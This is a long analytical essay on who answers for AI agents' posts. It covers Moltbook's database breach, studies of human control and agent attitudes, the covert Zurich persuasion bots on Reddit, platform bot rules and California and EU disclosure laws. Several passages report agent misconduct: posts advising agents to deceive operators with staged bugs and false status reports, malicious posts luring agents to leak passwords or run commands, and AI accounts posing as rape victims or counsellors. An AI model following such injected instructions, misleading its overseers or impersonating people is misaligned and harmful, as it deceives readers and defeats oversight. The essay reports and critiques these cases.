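In Moltbook's first few days, it wasn't safe to assume that an agent had written the posts under its name, though an owner who is "solely responsible" for an agent might at least expect that.

Schlicht had said publicly that he had written none of the site's code and had used AI to produce it. On 31 January the security company Wiz looked at the code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser and within minutes found a key to the site's database. Such keys can safely be public if the database has rules about what each visitor may read or change, but Moltbook's had none. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, anyone could read the access tokens of 1.5 million agents and use them to post as those agents. The database also exposed about 35,000 email addresses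 and thousands of private conversations, a few of which contained passwords to other services.

Moltbook blocked access to the most sensitive tables about an hour and a half after Wiz reported the problem. An hour later, Wiz found that outsiders could still edit any post on the site and confirmed this by changing a live one. Moltbook fixed the flaw within 13 minutes. The fix also prevented Wiz's researcher from restoring the post he had changed, and Moltbook deleted it.

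If the food bank's agent had been on Moltbook that week, a stranger could have changed its note about opening hours into an accusation against the baker, and readers would have seen it under the agent's name. Neither version of the terms deals with this properly. The January terms made the agent responsible for what it posted, but the stranger would have written the accusation. The March terms cover an agent's "actions or omissions", which don't include a stranger's edit. The charity's log would show the original wording, but the baker might not trust a log that the charity controls.

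The March clause came after the repairs, so it never applied while the database was open. If a similar hole appeared today, Moltbook could try to use the clause against an owner who lost money. But courts in many American states won't let a company use a contract to excuse its own gross negligence, and leaving a database open for anyone to edit could well count as that.

Wiz also found only about 17,000 owners for the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, although the terms allowed one agent per X account. Either Moltbook didn't enforce its limit or nobody had claimed most of the agents. If most were unclaimed, the new clause does little about them, because "your AI agents" only covers agents that belong to someone. A person harmed by an unclaimed agent would have no known owner to hold responsible, which was also the Matplotlib maintainer's problem.

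Other parties shape what an agent posts, even when nobody breaks in. Moltbook supplies instructions that agents fetch regularly, and Li found that posts following the site's suggestions received 4.9 times as much engagement as other posts. Other users supply instructions too. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the site's first seventeen days and flagged 18.28% as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Most of those were only manipulative in tone, a category the researchers admit may be too broad. But 3,378 posts, about 1.5% of the total, were openly malicious, including attempts to collect passwords or to get other agents to run commands. An agent that obeyed one could harm somebody even if its owner had done nothing but connect it to Moltbook.

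An article published by the Casualty Actuarial Society treats it as beyond serious dispute that agents are tools and that the law attributes their actions to their owners. That conclusion is too hasty for Moltbook, where a Wiz researcher altered a post without the agent doing anything. "Solely responsible" works as a rule about what Moltbook will accept from its users, but it is often wrong as an account of who caused a post.

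### How much of Moltbook was human

The opposite suspicion is that people wrote the posts themselves and attributed them to their agents. Moltbook used a puzzle to check that posters were agents, but 10a Labs notes that people could solve it by hand or with a language model and then post whatever they liked. Wiz concluded from the number of owners that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". That number doesn't show who wrote the posts, since one person can leave 88 agents running and never look at them.

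Li, of Tsinghua University, tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. OpenClaw wakes agents on a schedule, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, and unplanned prompts from its owner should make those intervals less even. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. It is zero for an agent that posts exactly every four hours and exceeds one for an account that posts five times in an hour and then posts nothing for two days.

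Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1.0 as human-influenced. The remaining 29.9% were unclear. The 54.8% is probably the source of the 54% figure that Shambaugh cited when he considered whether a person had posed as MJ Rathbun. It is a share of accounts, not of activity, and an owner who tells an agent to post something is not posing as a bot.

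An accident gave Li a way to check the method. After the security failure, Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours and cancelled every agent's credentials, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reasoned that people who were actively running their agents would return first. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. (That baseline is lower than the 54.8% above, presumably because it counts a different set of accounts. The gap is still wide if one uses the higher figure.)

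The test shows that irregular accounts tended to have attentive owners, but not that the owners chose the words. Li also looked for promotional language and other signs of human direction in the posts, and for telltale features of the owners' X accounts, but neither was significantly related to timing. Li takes this to mean that the signals measure different things. The lack of a relationship also leaves the restart as the main support for the classification.

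A more basic problem is that agents can post irregularly without human help. *Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that very regular posting is good evidence of automation but lists reasons an agent might post off schedule, such as being mentioned, reaching the site's request limit, its owner's laptop shutting down, or waking up and deciding not to post. One long gap can be enough to put an agent in Li's human-influenced range. An agent that posts exactly every four hours for two weeks, except for one 44-hour break, has a coefficient of about 1.02, just inside that range, unless the calculation leaves out the break. *Form Without Function* found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents it examined, counting comments as well as posts. The busiest of them had taken 58,995 actions, typically about a hundredth of a second apart, which is too fast for a person.

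Some of the activity probably came from neither people nor agents in the usual sense. Li traced 32% of all comments to four closely coordinated accounts, and 10a Labs found spam campaigns that peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute. A simple script can post this way without a language model. It is therefore safer to treat the 15.3% as a rough minimum for agents working alone than to treat the 54.8% as a measure of human control.

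This uncertainty matters to someone an agent has defamed mainly when they have to prove actual malice, which is much easier if the owner wrote the words.

### How the agents describe humans

An agent can also misrepresent its owner without defaming anyone, by publishing opinions the owner doesn't hold. *How Agents Represent Humans* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) studies the related question of what agents on Moltbook write about humans in general.

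They searched an archive of 1,084,831 posts, exported in April 2026, for sentence patterns that often contain generalisations, such as "humans are" or "why do humans always". After removing advertisements and posts about cryptocurrency, they had 17,343 sentences from 14,729 posts. They then used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to classify whether each sentence made a general claim about humans, what the claim was about, and whether it was positive, negative or neutral. Three students independently labelled 280 of the sentences. GPT-5.1's labels matched the students' majority label 90% of the time on whether there was a generalisation, 76% on its subject and 88% on its tone.

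About 10,900 sentences generalising about humans passed. Slightly over half were descriptions such as "Humans crave attention", and most of those were neutral. The other 5,248 judged humans on their competence, morality, friendliness or independence, and 73% of these judgments were negative. Competence was the most common subject, at 68.5%, and humans were typically portrayed as slow, forgetful or unable to understand. Across all the generalisations, the negative share stayed between about 40% and 46% throughout the period.

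These rates describe a small part of the site, because fewer than 1.4% of posts contained even a candidate sentence. The ten most active agents accounted for at most about 17% of any category, so a few prolific agents didn't produce the pattern. But Xu and colleagues counted agents, and one owner can run dozens of them, so there may be fewer people behind the insults than agents posting them.

The study can't show whether agents often express contempt their owners don't share, because it has no information about what any owner thinks. Some owners may have used persona files to give their agents a sneering robot character, and Li traced most of the viral posts, including hostile ones, to accounts with signs of human prompting. The method would also miss the most direct kind of misrepresentation, in which an agent falsely states its owner's opinion. It would exclude "My human thinks the council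 is corrupt", for example, because the sentence concerns one person. To measure misrepresentation, researchers would have to record owners' opinions before their agents post, then compare those opinions with the posts. They would also need to ask readers whose opinion they took each post to express.

Xu and colleagues found a small group of posts that bears on the owner's duty to monitor. The posts recommended ways for agents to manage their operators, such as staging bugs, delaying replies or sending false status reports. It isn't known whether any agent followed this advice. Still, an owner who monitors an agent by asking it how things are going relies on the agent's own account, and the posts on the site are a better record.

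## Reddit's rules on bots after a covert experiment

The terms of Moltbook and X state who is responsible once an agent has posted. A platform can also decide beforehand whether an agent may post and what readers must be told about it. Reddit, a site of thousands of volunteer-moderated forums, announced rules of this kind in March 2026. A year earlier, it had learned that university researchers had spent four months running unlabelled AI accounts in one of its forums.

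### The accounts on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, even partly, they award its writer a "delta". The forum had about 3.8 million members, and its rules banned undisclosed bots and AI-generated text.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich used the forum to measure how persuasive language models are. Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reports that the team started with 34 accounts. Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, hiding their posts from everyone else, while the other 13 kept posting. The moderators counted about 1,700 comments, or roughly 14 a day, which the team called negligible in a forum with about 7,000 posts a day.

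According to the team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the system discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the rest to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also used a separate model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the third condition, a model the team had trained on past delta-winning comments imitated the forum's style.

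The system wrote 16 replies to every post. Another language model compared them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and one of the accounts published the winner, usually after about 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed each comment for harmful or unethical content.

The review let through accounts with invented personas, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes another account that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The team had permitted such personas. Willison (2025) quotes its prompt, which prohibited lying about facts and real events but allowed the model to "make up a persona" with past experiences. These instructions conflict, because whether a speaker was raped is a fact about a real event.

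In the prompt for guessing people's characteristics, the researchers told the model that the users had given informed consent, so it needn't worry about ethics or privacy, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Nobody had asked the users for consent, and the team presumably included the false claim to keep the model from refusing.

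### Who answered for the comments

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had finished. The moderators told members on 26 April, in a post headed *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). They listed the accounts and left the comments up so that people could see what they had replied to. They had already complained to the university, asking it to apologise publicly and to oppose publication. They also objected that, after the ethics committee had reviewed arguments about values, the team switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

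The committee replied that it had formally warned the principal investigator and would coordinate with online communities before future studies. It had no power to prevent publication, and the university thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the risks to members were minimal. But Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", announced formal legal demands and banned all the accounts. The researchers then decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they also apologised and gave up using the data. The comments had already circulated, and *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) later analysed 1,532 of them for the identities and rhetorical tactics the accounts had used.

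The researchers argued that the experiment could be realistic only if people were unaware of it, and that the ethics committee had approved their approach. But the committee had also advised them to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules. The university said this advice wasn't legally binding.

Responsibility is easier to assign here than in the Matplotlib affair. A researcher read every comment before an account published it, so nobody could blame the agent's autonomy, just as Andy Ayrey could not blame it for the posts he approved. The members never learned the researchers' names, because the university and the moderators kept them private. But the members knew which institution to complain to, and that was enough to produce a warning, an apology and a change in how the university reviews such studies.

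### Why the persuasion figures are hard to rely on

The draft reports that 18% of the personalised replies, 17% of the generic ones and 9% of those in the forum's own style earned a delta, compared with 3% of human comments. By these figures, the personalised replies did better than 99% of the forum's regular commenters.

Much of that advantage may come from lying. People who have never worked in a shelter usually won't claim they have, while the models could choose whatever life story suited the argument. Willison suspects that the experiment compared commenters who were free to invent experiences with commenters who stuck to their own, and that the result might have been the same if humans had written both sets of comments. To separate the effect of invented experiences from the effect of using AI, the team would have needed a condition in which the models could not invent a persona.

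Another problem is that the accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the team dropped those that were later deleted, leaving 478. If people tended to delete their posts after an argument that went badly, the remaining ones would make the replies look more persuasive than they were. Deletions alone probably can't explain the result, though. Assuming the three groups were about the same size, the accounts earned a delta on roughly 70 of the 478 posts. Even if none of the deleted posts had led to a delta, the rate across all 1,061 would be nearly 7%, more than twice the human figure.

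It is also unclear what a delta measures. Users give up nothing by awarding one, and they may do so for a good point without changing their mind for long. The team didn't follow up with anyone. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* adds that the study didn't control for trolls, how the delta system works, or other bots, some of which may have received the arguments.

The draft emphasizes that no member ever voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the forum seems to have discouraged members from saying so. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to explain that members could discuss the fake accounts in that thread without breaking Rule 3, which otherwise limits such accusations. Reddit's own systems had caught 21 of the 34 accounts in two weeks.

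One comparison within the study is more informative, because the same models wrote all the replies under the same rules. Guessing the poster's age, race and politics, the most intrusive part of the experiment, raised the success rate by about one percentage point, well within the margin of error.

### Covert persuasion in private chats

A much better experiment on covert persuasion appeared in November 2026, but it took place in private conversations. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used the same chatbot without the instruction, and some of these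 had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot argued openly against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open argument moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects would equal shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero in this study.

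Part of the explanation is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to steer users towards economics. But people who did encounter it barely changed their views either. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing remark is a weak argument. The covert mentions had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open debate.

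This experiment doesn't show that covert agents on Reddit are harmless. Its participants knew that they were talking to a machine but not that it was trying to persuade them, whereas members of r/changemyview had asked to be persuaded but didn't know that a machine was doing it. The members' situation was closer to the open debate, which had a large effect. An agent on a public forum can also search for people who are already discussing its subject instead of waiting for the subject to come up.

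Neither study compared labelled replies with unlabelled ones, so neither can show how much a label would have protected anyone.

The chatbot experiment does suggest that a company with a popular chatbot could lose customers by covertly trying to persuade them. People with the covert version were slightly more likely to think that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. The risk of losing customers may restrain companies, but not someone running thirteen disposable Reddit accounts, who has none.

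### Name tags for bots and checks for suspicious accounts

PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) reports that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced the new rules on 25 March 2026 under the title "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". After the Zurich affair, Reddit had said it was improving its detection, but Huffman presented the rules as a response to the spread of AI in general.

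Reddit uses the label "[App]" to mark accounts that use automation in ways it permits. Developers register their accounts to get the label. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), Reddit was already labelling what some of these apps posted, and on 31 March it began to show the label on their profiles too.

Everyone else has nothing to prove unless Reddit's systems detect signs of automation, in which case Reddit may ask the account to confirm that there is a person behind it. TechYes' *Reddit human verification bots crackdown* (2026) reports that Huffman named "web agents" as a possible trigger but expected such cases to be rare. The user can respond with a passkey or Face ID, and Reddit was considering other methods, including World ID, which scans people's eyes. An account that fails may face restrictions, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt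 some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Age-verification laws in some countries and American states may require official identification. Huffman wrote that Reddit wanted to know that a person was there, "not who that person is" (quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026)).

This is a reasonable compromise for a site where people discuss their debts and illnesses under invented names. It avoids most of the harm that compulsory registration of agents would do to anonymous speakers. But a reader who sees "[App]" knows that a machine is posting without necessarily knowing for whom.

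A more basic weakness of the check for humans is that it shows only that a person was present when Reddit asked, not that a person writes the posts. If the food bank's director ran her agent from an ordinary Reddit account and never registered it, she would be breaking the rule on labels. But if Reddit became suspicious, she could pass the check by touching the fingerprint sensor on her phone, then let the agent continue. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) points out that the Zurich accounts would have passed too, because a researcher was behind each one. It adds that Reddit's sitewide rules allow people to write their posts with AI.

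### The July figures, missed bots and wrongly flagged people

In July 2026 Reddit reported that its systems were stopping about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day and that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20% in a year (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*). Reddit also cancelled nearly 2 million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026).

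Press accounts disagree about the 23 million figure. Hutchinson describes it as the number of spam views Reddit has to deal with each day, whereas 24matins' *Reddit dégaine sa propre IA pour freiner le spam* (2026) describes it as the number Reddit blocks. If 24matins is right, the figure must be an estimate of the views the blocked posts would have received, about 900 each, because people can't view a blocked post.

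On either reading, the figures cover only what Reddit caught, which was mainly spam. Unlike spam, the Zurich comments were polite, on topic and few in number. A filter that looks for bulk posting and coordinated votes could improve a great deal and still miss thirteen accounts that write fourteen such comments a day.

Novaknown, a little-known site, makes the most detailed complaint about bots that go undetected. It lists sellers who offered upvotes for two cents and new Reddit accounts for about nine cents on 2 November 2026. A company could use these to promote a fake customer's recommendation until chatbots repeat it as the opinion of "people on Reddit". Novaknown concludes that a significant share of what people read on Reddit probably wasn't written by its supposed author. The prices show that cheating is cheap but not how common it is, and the advertisements may exaggerate what the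 sellers can deliver.

Complaints from people whom Reddit wrongly took for bots are harder to assess, because the published totals don't separate correct decisions from mistakes. Mistakes are bound to occur at this scale. On a site with 100 million daily users, a system that wrongly challenged only one in 10,000 would challenge 10,000 people a day by mistake. Most of them could resolve the problem in seconds with a fingerprint. It would be harder for people with old phones, and for people who share a device with someone they have reason to hide the account from. A system that measures how quickly an account writes may also mistake heavy users of translation or dictation software for bots.

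Stricter detection would therefore catch more covert agents but also challenge more innocent people. Asking before restricting an account, as Reddit does, is a sensible way to reduce the burden on innocent people, provided that those who can't use the offered methods have somebody to appeal to.

### What six platforms require of an agent that replies

Other platforms have quite different rules. The table summarises their published rules for automated accounts that reply to people, mostly as they stood in 2025 and early 2026. Platforms revise these rules often, so an operator should read the current version before connecting an agent.

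| Platform | Permission | Label | Human behind the agent | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Developer registers the account; individual forums can add bans | "[App]" | Confirmed only if the account looks suspicious, and not named | Restriction or removal |
| X | Prior written approval for AI bots that reply | "Automated" | Label links to the account in charge | Suspension |
| Bluesky | Only where the user has tagged the bot | Bot label that the operator applies | No name required | Takedown |
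| LinkedIn | Terms ban bots that comment or message without authorisation | None, as such accounts aren't allowed | Profiles must belong to real people | Restriction or closure |
| GitHub | Generally allowed; projects can set their own limits | "Bot" tag for registered apps, but not for ordinary accounts | A human must accept the terms and answer for the account, but needn't be public | Suspension |
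| Wikipedia (English) | Volunteers approve each bot and its tasks | Bot status and a recognisable username | Operator's username is public | Block |

The food bank's agent only answers people who mention the charity, so Bluesky's rule would allow it without further steps. On X the director would need approval first, and on LinkedIn she couldn't use it at all. On Reddit she would register it and then check each forum's rules. If she connected the same agent to all four platforms at once, she would probably break several rules without noticing.

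GitHub's rules let the responsible human stay out of public view, which helps explain why Scott Shambaugh had so much trouble. Wikipedia comes closer to what he needed. Its bot operators can use pseudonyms, but each has a page where other editors can complain, and administrators can block a bot whose operator doesn't respond. This works because editors review a bot's proposed task before it starts. Few commercial platforms could review millions of accounts this way. Even on Wikipedia, the review depends on operators asking first, which the owner of the agent called Tom evidently hadn't done to the editors' satisfaction.

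Written rules are also an imperfect guide to enforcement. According to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026), X offers autonomous features of its own, yet its head of product, Nikita Bier, threatened to ban anyone who experimented with OpenClaw-style automation. An operator on X could reasonably conclude that the company favors its own agents over other people's.

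X is also testing labels for individual posts. At a conference in New York on 10 November 2026, its head of brand safety presented sample labels that show whether and how AI was used in a post, and the basis for the automated system's assessment. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, explains that giving reasons should help people challenge mistakes, and that X hopes to train the system on their objections. He also expects false positives to annoy people who post their own work.

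These labels describe the content of a post, whereas "Automated" and "[App]" describe the account. If the director writes a post herself and illustrates it with an AI-generated picture of a loaf, X might label it. If her agent copies the opening hours word for word from the charity's website, there may be no generated text to detect, although no person decided to publish the post. Readers need the account label to know whether anyone at the charity stands behind a post, though the post label is more useful for judging a photograph.

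### The argument for letting people send agents

All of these rules assume that a platform may decide whether agents can use it. Two papers from July 2026 challenge that assumption.

Pattison and colleagues, who include Noam Kolt, start from a principle they call delegation. If you are entitled to use a service, you should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent you have authorised. The agent needs no rights of its own, because it is only your means of exercising a right you already have. Their second principle is that agents should identify themselves and the people they act for, and platforms should disclose how they treat agents. Their third is that platforms should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, and by the least restrictive means available.

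Pattison and colleagues complain that platforms treat a person's assistant like a malicious bot. The rules were written for older bots, which mostly served companies that copied prices or harvested data. An agent that compares prices, cancels subscriptions or disputes charges could give ordinary people help that only the wealthy can now afford. It could also free them from feeds designed to hold their attention. Platforms have a commercial reason to prevent this, and the law lets them. Pattison and colleagues cite a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, in which a preliminary injunction suggests that an agent needs authorisation from the platform as well as from the user.

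*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) makes an economic version of the argument. It defines a delegation right as the account holder's authority to have an automated proxy use the privileges she already has. She can revoke this authority at any time, and the proxy acts in her name and can't do anything she couldn't.

In their model, a user, an agent company and a platform each invest before they know how they will divide the gains. The director might spend weeks teaching an agent how the charity answers questions on a particular site, and the agent's maker might adapt its software to that site. If the platform can then block the agent at will, it can demand most of the gains in exchange for access. The other two foresee this and invest less, which economists call a hold-up problem. The model divides the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds to every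 possible combination of the others. A platform with a veto adds a great deal to every combination, so the user and the agent company get less.

Giving users an unconditional right to delegate reduces that problem but creates another. The agent's maker doesn't bear all the harm its product does to the platform or to other users, so it spends too little on preventing it. Zhang and Xu therefore favour certified delegation. If an agent meets verifiable standards, for example on authorisation, record-keeping and how often it acts, the platform can't refuse it access merely because it is a machine. The platform can still exclude all other agents. Their simulations support this arrangement, but they chose the parameters for illustration, so the results show how the model behaves and don't measure any real platform.

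The argument is most persuasive when the agent reads or buys something. A shop loses little if a program fills in the order form, as long as somebody pays. Whether the argument also applies to conversation depends on whether human writing is the purpose of the place or just one way of taking part. The moderators of r/changemyview consider it the purpose. They call the forum "a decidedly human space", and its members come to test their views against what other people think and have lived through. An agent can't offer that on its operator's behalf, even if the operator has every right to be there.

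Neither paper's argument would justify the Zurich accounts. They didn't disclose that they were AI, which violates the principle of transparency, and they posed as people who didn't exist, so they weren't speaking for any account holder. A labelled agent that states its owner's real opinion is a much harder case. The forum's rule prohibits *undisclosed* AI, and a supporter of delegation could argue that requiring a label is less restrictive than a ban and that members who dislike agents can scroll past them.

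### Volume and the work of volunteers

Readers can easily scroll past one reply, but not thousands. Writing comments takes time, which has always limited how much each person can post. Delegating to an agent removes that limit without changing anyone's right to comment. One comment a day is modest, and any member could write it themselves. But if just 1% of r/changemyview's 3.8 million members had agents that posted that often, they would add 38,000 comments a day to a forum that had about 7,000 posts a day in 2025.

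Zhang and Xu acknowledge part of this. They list system load and the blurring of human and machine communication among the legitimate reasons to regulate agents, and their certified agents would have to respect rate limits. But a rate limit on each agent doesn't limit how many there are. A forum would also have to limit the total number of agents and decide whose to admit.

Computing is also easier to pay for than moderation. A platform can buy more servers or charge agents for access, but the people who read the additional comments are mostly volunteers. Using an agent saves a comment's author time, but moderators still have to judge whether the comment is civil and on topic. An essay on mediastreet.ie describes Reddit's moderators as worn down by a flood of chatbot-made content and its users as increasingly suspicious of one another. Matplotlib's human-in-the-loop rule also helps protect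 volunteers' time.

Agents also harm a forum by making its members suspicious of one another, though labelled agents do this less than covert ones. After the Zurich experiment, Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could work if they didn't (quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025)). Writing a careful reply to a stranger takes time, and members may stop doing it if the stranger is probably software.

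Supporters of delegation can reply that volunteers' workload is a concrete harm that justifies a restriction under their principles. That is fair, and Zhang and Xu's own model supports platform control where harm to third parties outweighs the gains from automation. The remaining disagreement is about who decides. A general presumption in favour of agents would require each group of volunteers to show that its restriction was necessary, which adds work for people already short of time. It makes more sense to apply the presumption to reading, buying and managing one's own account, and to let communities choose whether agents may speak in them. Bluesky's rule that a bot should reply only to people who have tagged it is a good default for communities that haven't decided. The food bank's agent could still answer people who tag it to ask when to collect a parcel.

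## Disclosure laws in California and the European Union

Platforms choose whether to require labels and can drop them at any time, but some legislatures have made disclosure a legal duty. California passed the best-known American law in 2018, when most automated accounts ran on simple scripts. The European Union's rules began to apply in August 2026. Both mainly aim to reveal that a machine is speaking and do much less to reveal whom it speaks for.

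### What California's bot law prohibits

California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* took effect on 1 July 2019. It prohibits using a bot to communicate online with people in California with the intent to mislead them about its "artificial identity". The ban applies only if the person using the bot also intends to deceive them about the content of the message in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses that the account is a bot isn't liable.

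According to Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019), a bot is an automated account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts do not come from a person. The test applies to the whole account. If the food bank's director writes a third of the posts herself and leaves the rest to her agent, the account may not count as a bot, even though nobody could tell from a single post whether she or the agent wrote it. Whether an account counts as a bot is also doubtful if its operator approves every draft, as Andy Ayrey did for Truth Terminal.

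The requirement of intent excludes most careless operators. The director gave no thought to whether readers would take her agent for a volunteer, so she didn't intend to mislead them. Even an operator who deliberately hides that his agent is a machine stays within the law if he isn't trying to deceive anyone about the content of its messages. If he lies to make a sale, ordinary fraud and consumer law usually cover the lie already, so the bot law adds little.

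The law imposes no duty on platforms. An early draft would have required large platforms to accept reports of suspected bots and act on them. The Legislature dropped that requirement after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that people would use such reports to silence human opponents.

No enforcement action under the law was publicly known by December 2026. The law has no penalty of its own, so California's attorney general would have to enforce it through the state's general unfair competition law. The attorney general would also have to prove what the operator intended.

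In 2025 the Legislature considered a much stricter version of the 2018 law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) explains that the bill would have required bots to identify themselves before interacting with anyone, to answer truthfully when asked what they were, and not to pose as human. The bill did not require intent to deceive and was not limited to sales and votes. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) records that the judiciary committee approved the bill 13–0 and warns that the bill's new civil penalty could impose significant costs on the state's courts. The bill stalled in committee on 29 August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), and the 2018 wording remains in force.

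A narrower bill succeeded a year later. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) gives the text of the law, which was completed on 28 September 2026 and prohibits businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue from presenting a customer service chatbot as human. These businesses must also disclose that the chatbot is a machine whenever a reasonable customer would probably take it for a person, even if they did not mean to mislead anyone. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later violation. It should take effect in January 2027. Another California law already requires a similar disclosure from companion chatbots, which people talk to for company.

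Other states also focus on trade. Since 2025, Maine has required businesses to notify consumers when a chatbot might mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. Utah generally requires a business to disclose its use of generative AI in a consumer transaction only if the customer clearly asks. None of these laws covers an agent that argues about religion or gossips about a neighbour.

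### The European duty to reveal an agent in conversation

By contrast, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is based on the principle that people should normally know when they are dealing with AI, whatever the subject. It sets separate duties for developers (which the Act calls "providers") and operators ("deployers"). These duties can apply to companies outside the EU if people use the AI's output within it.

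The first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 50* requires the developer of an AI system that interacts directly with people to design it so that they know they are interacting with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, interpret this exception narrowly. There must be almost no doubt that the person is interacting with AI, and a general awareness that chatbots exist isn't enough. The guidelines list bots on social networks among the systems the duty covers.

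The food bank's agent would therefore have to disclose that it is an AI when it answered the man who asked about the bakery. One prominent notice at the start of an exchange will usually be enough, but the agent must also do so if someone asks or seems confused. A line in the terms of use isn't enough, and neither is a vague word such as "assistant", so Reddit's "[App]" label may also be too vague.

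The duty to disclose depends on how much the operator has delegated. If a person properly reviews the agent's draft and sends it, the reader is dealing with that person, and no notice is necessary. The Commission adds that the possibility of human review doesn't remove the duty. The director wouldn't need a notice if she checked and sent each reply herself, but she would if she gave the agent standing permission to reply and read the log on Fridays.

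The Commission goes further than the Act by wanting agents to disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". This is the closest either California or the EU comes to requiring an agent to name its operator. California's law requires only that readers learn that the account is a bot, and Article 50 itself requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The guidelines aren't binding, and a developer threatened with a fine could argue that the Commission had invented the duty to identify the operator. The Commission could reply that people can't make an informed decision about an agent without knowing whose authority it has. That is sensible policy, but it reads a lot into a sentence that doesn't mention operators, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

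If the Court agreed with the Commission, the Matplotlib maintainer would have been entitled to more information than the name MJ Rathbun on a blog. The guidelines suggest that an agent could prove whom it speaks for with electronic credentials stored in the EU's digital identity wallets, which a prankster using the food bank's logo wouldn't have.

It can be hard to decide who the developer is when an operator has put an agent together from parts. The Act's exemption for free and open-source software doesn't extend to Article 50, but the guidelines exempt the makers of components that aren't complete AI systems. OpenClaw can't produce text until its user connects a language model, so its makers could argue that they supply only a component. The company behind the model could reply that Article 50 applies to systems and not to models alone. The Commission treats an organisation as the developer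 if it builds an interactive system in-house and puts it into service under its own name, and a strict authority might say that the food bank's director did this when she connected OpenClaw to a model. It seems a stretch to call her a developer for installing a program and writing a page of instructions, but if she isn't one, it may be hard to find anyone who owes the duty.

### Marking generated text and labelling public affairs

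Developers must also mark their systems' output in a way that other software can detect. The mark can be invisible to readers, and it doesn't replace the notice in a conversation. The duty covers text, images, audio and video, including an agent's posts, but not computer code, single words or an agent's clicks in a browser.

Text is the hardest of these to mark. An image file can carry hidden data about its origin, but a post on X is only a string of characters. One technique makes the model slightly favour certain words, and a detector then looks for an unusual number of them. This can work on an essay, but a reply like "Sadly yes, and we have ended the partnership" has only eight words, which gives the detector little to count. The Act requires marking to be effective and robust only as far as is technically feasible, which gives developers some leeway with short posts.

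Under the last duty, an operator who uses AI to generate or manipulate text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest" must disclose that the text is artificial. The Commission interprets public interest broadly enough to include local politics, public health and consumer safety. An AI-written summary of a town council's decision needs a label, while an ordinary product description doesn't. Private letters and messages in small closed groups don't need one because they aren't published. Operators must also label deepfake images, audio and video.

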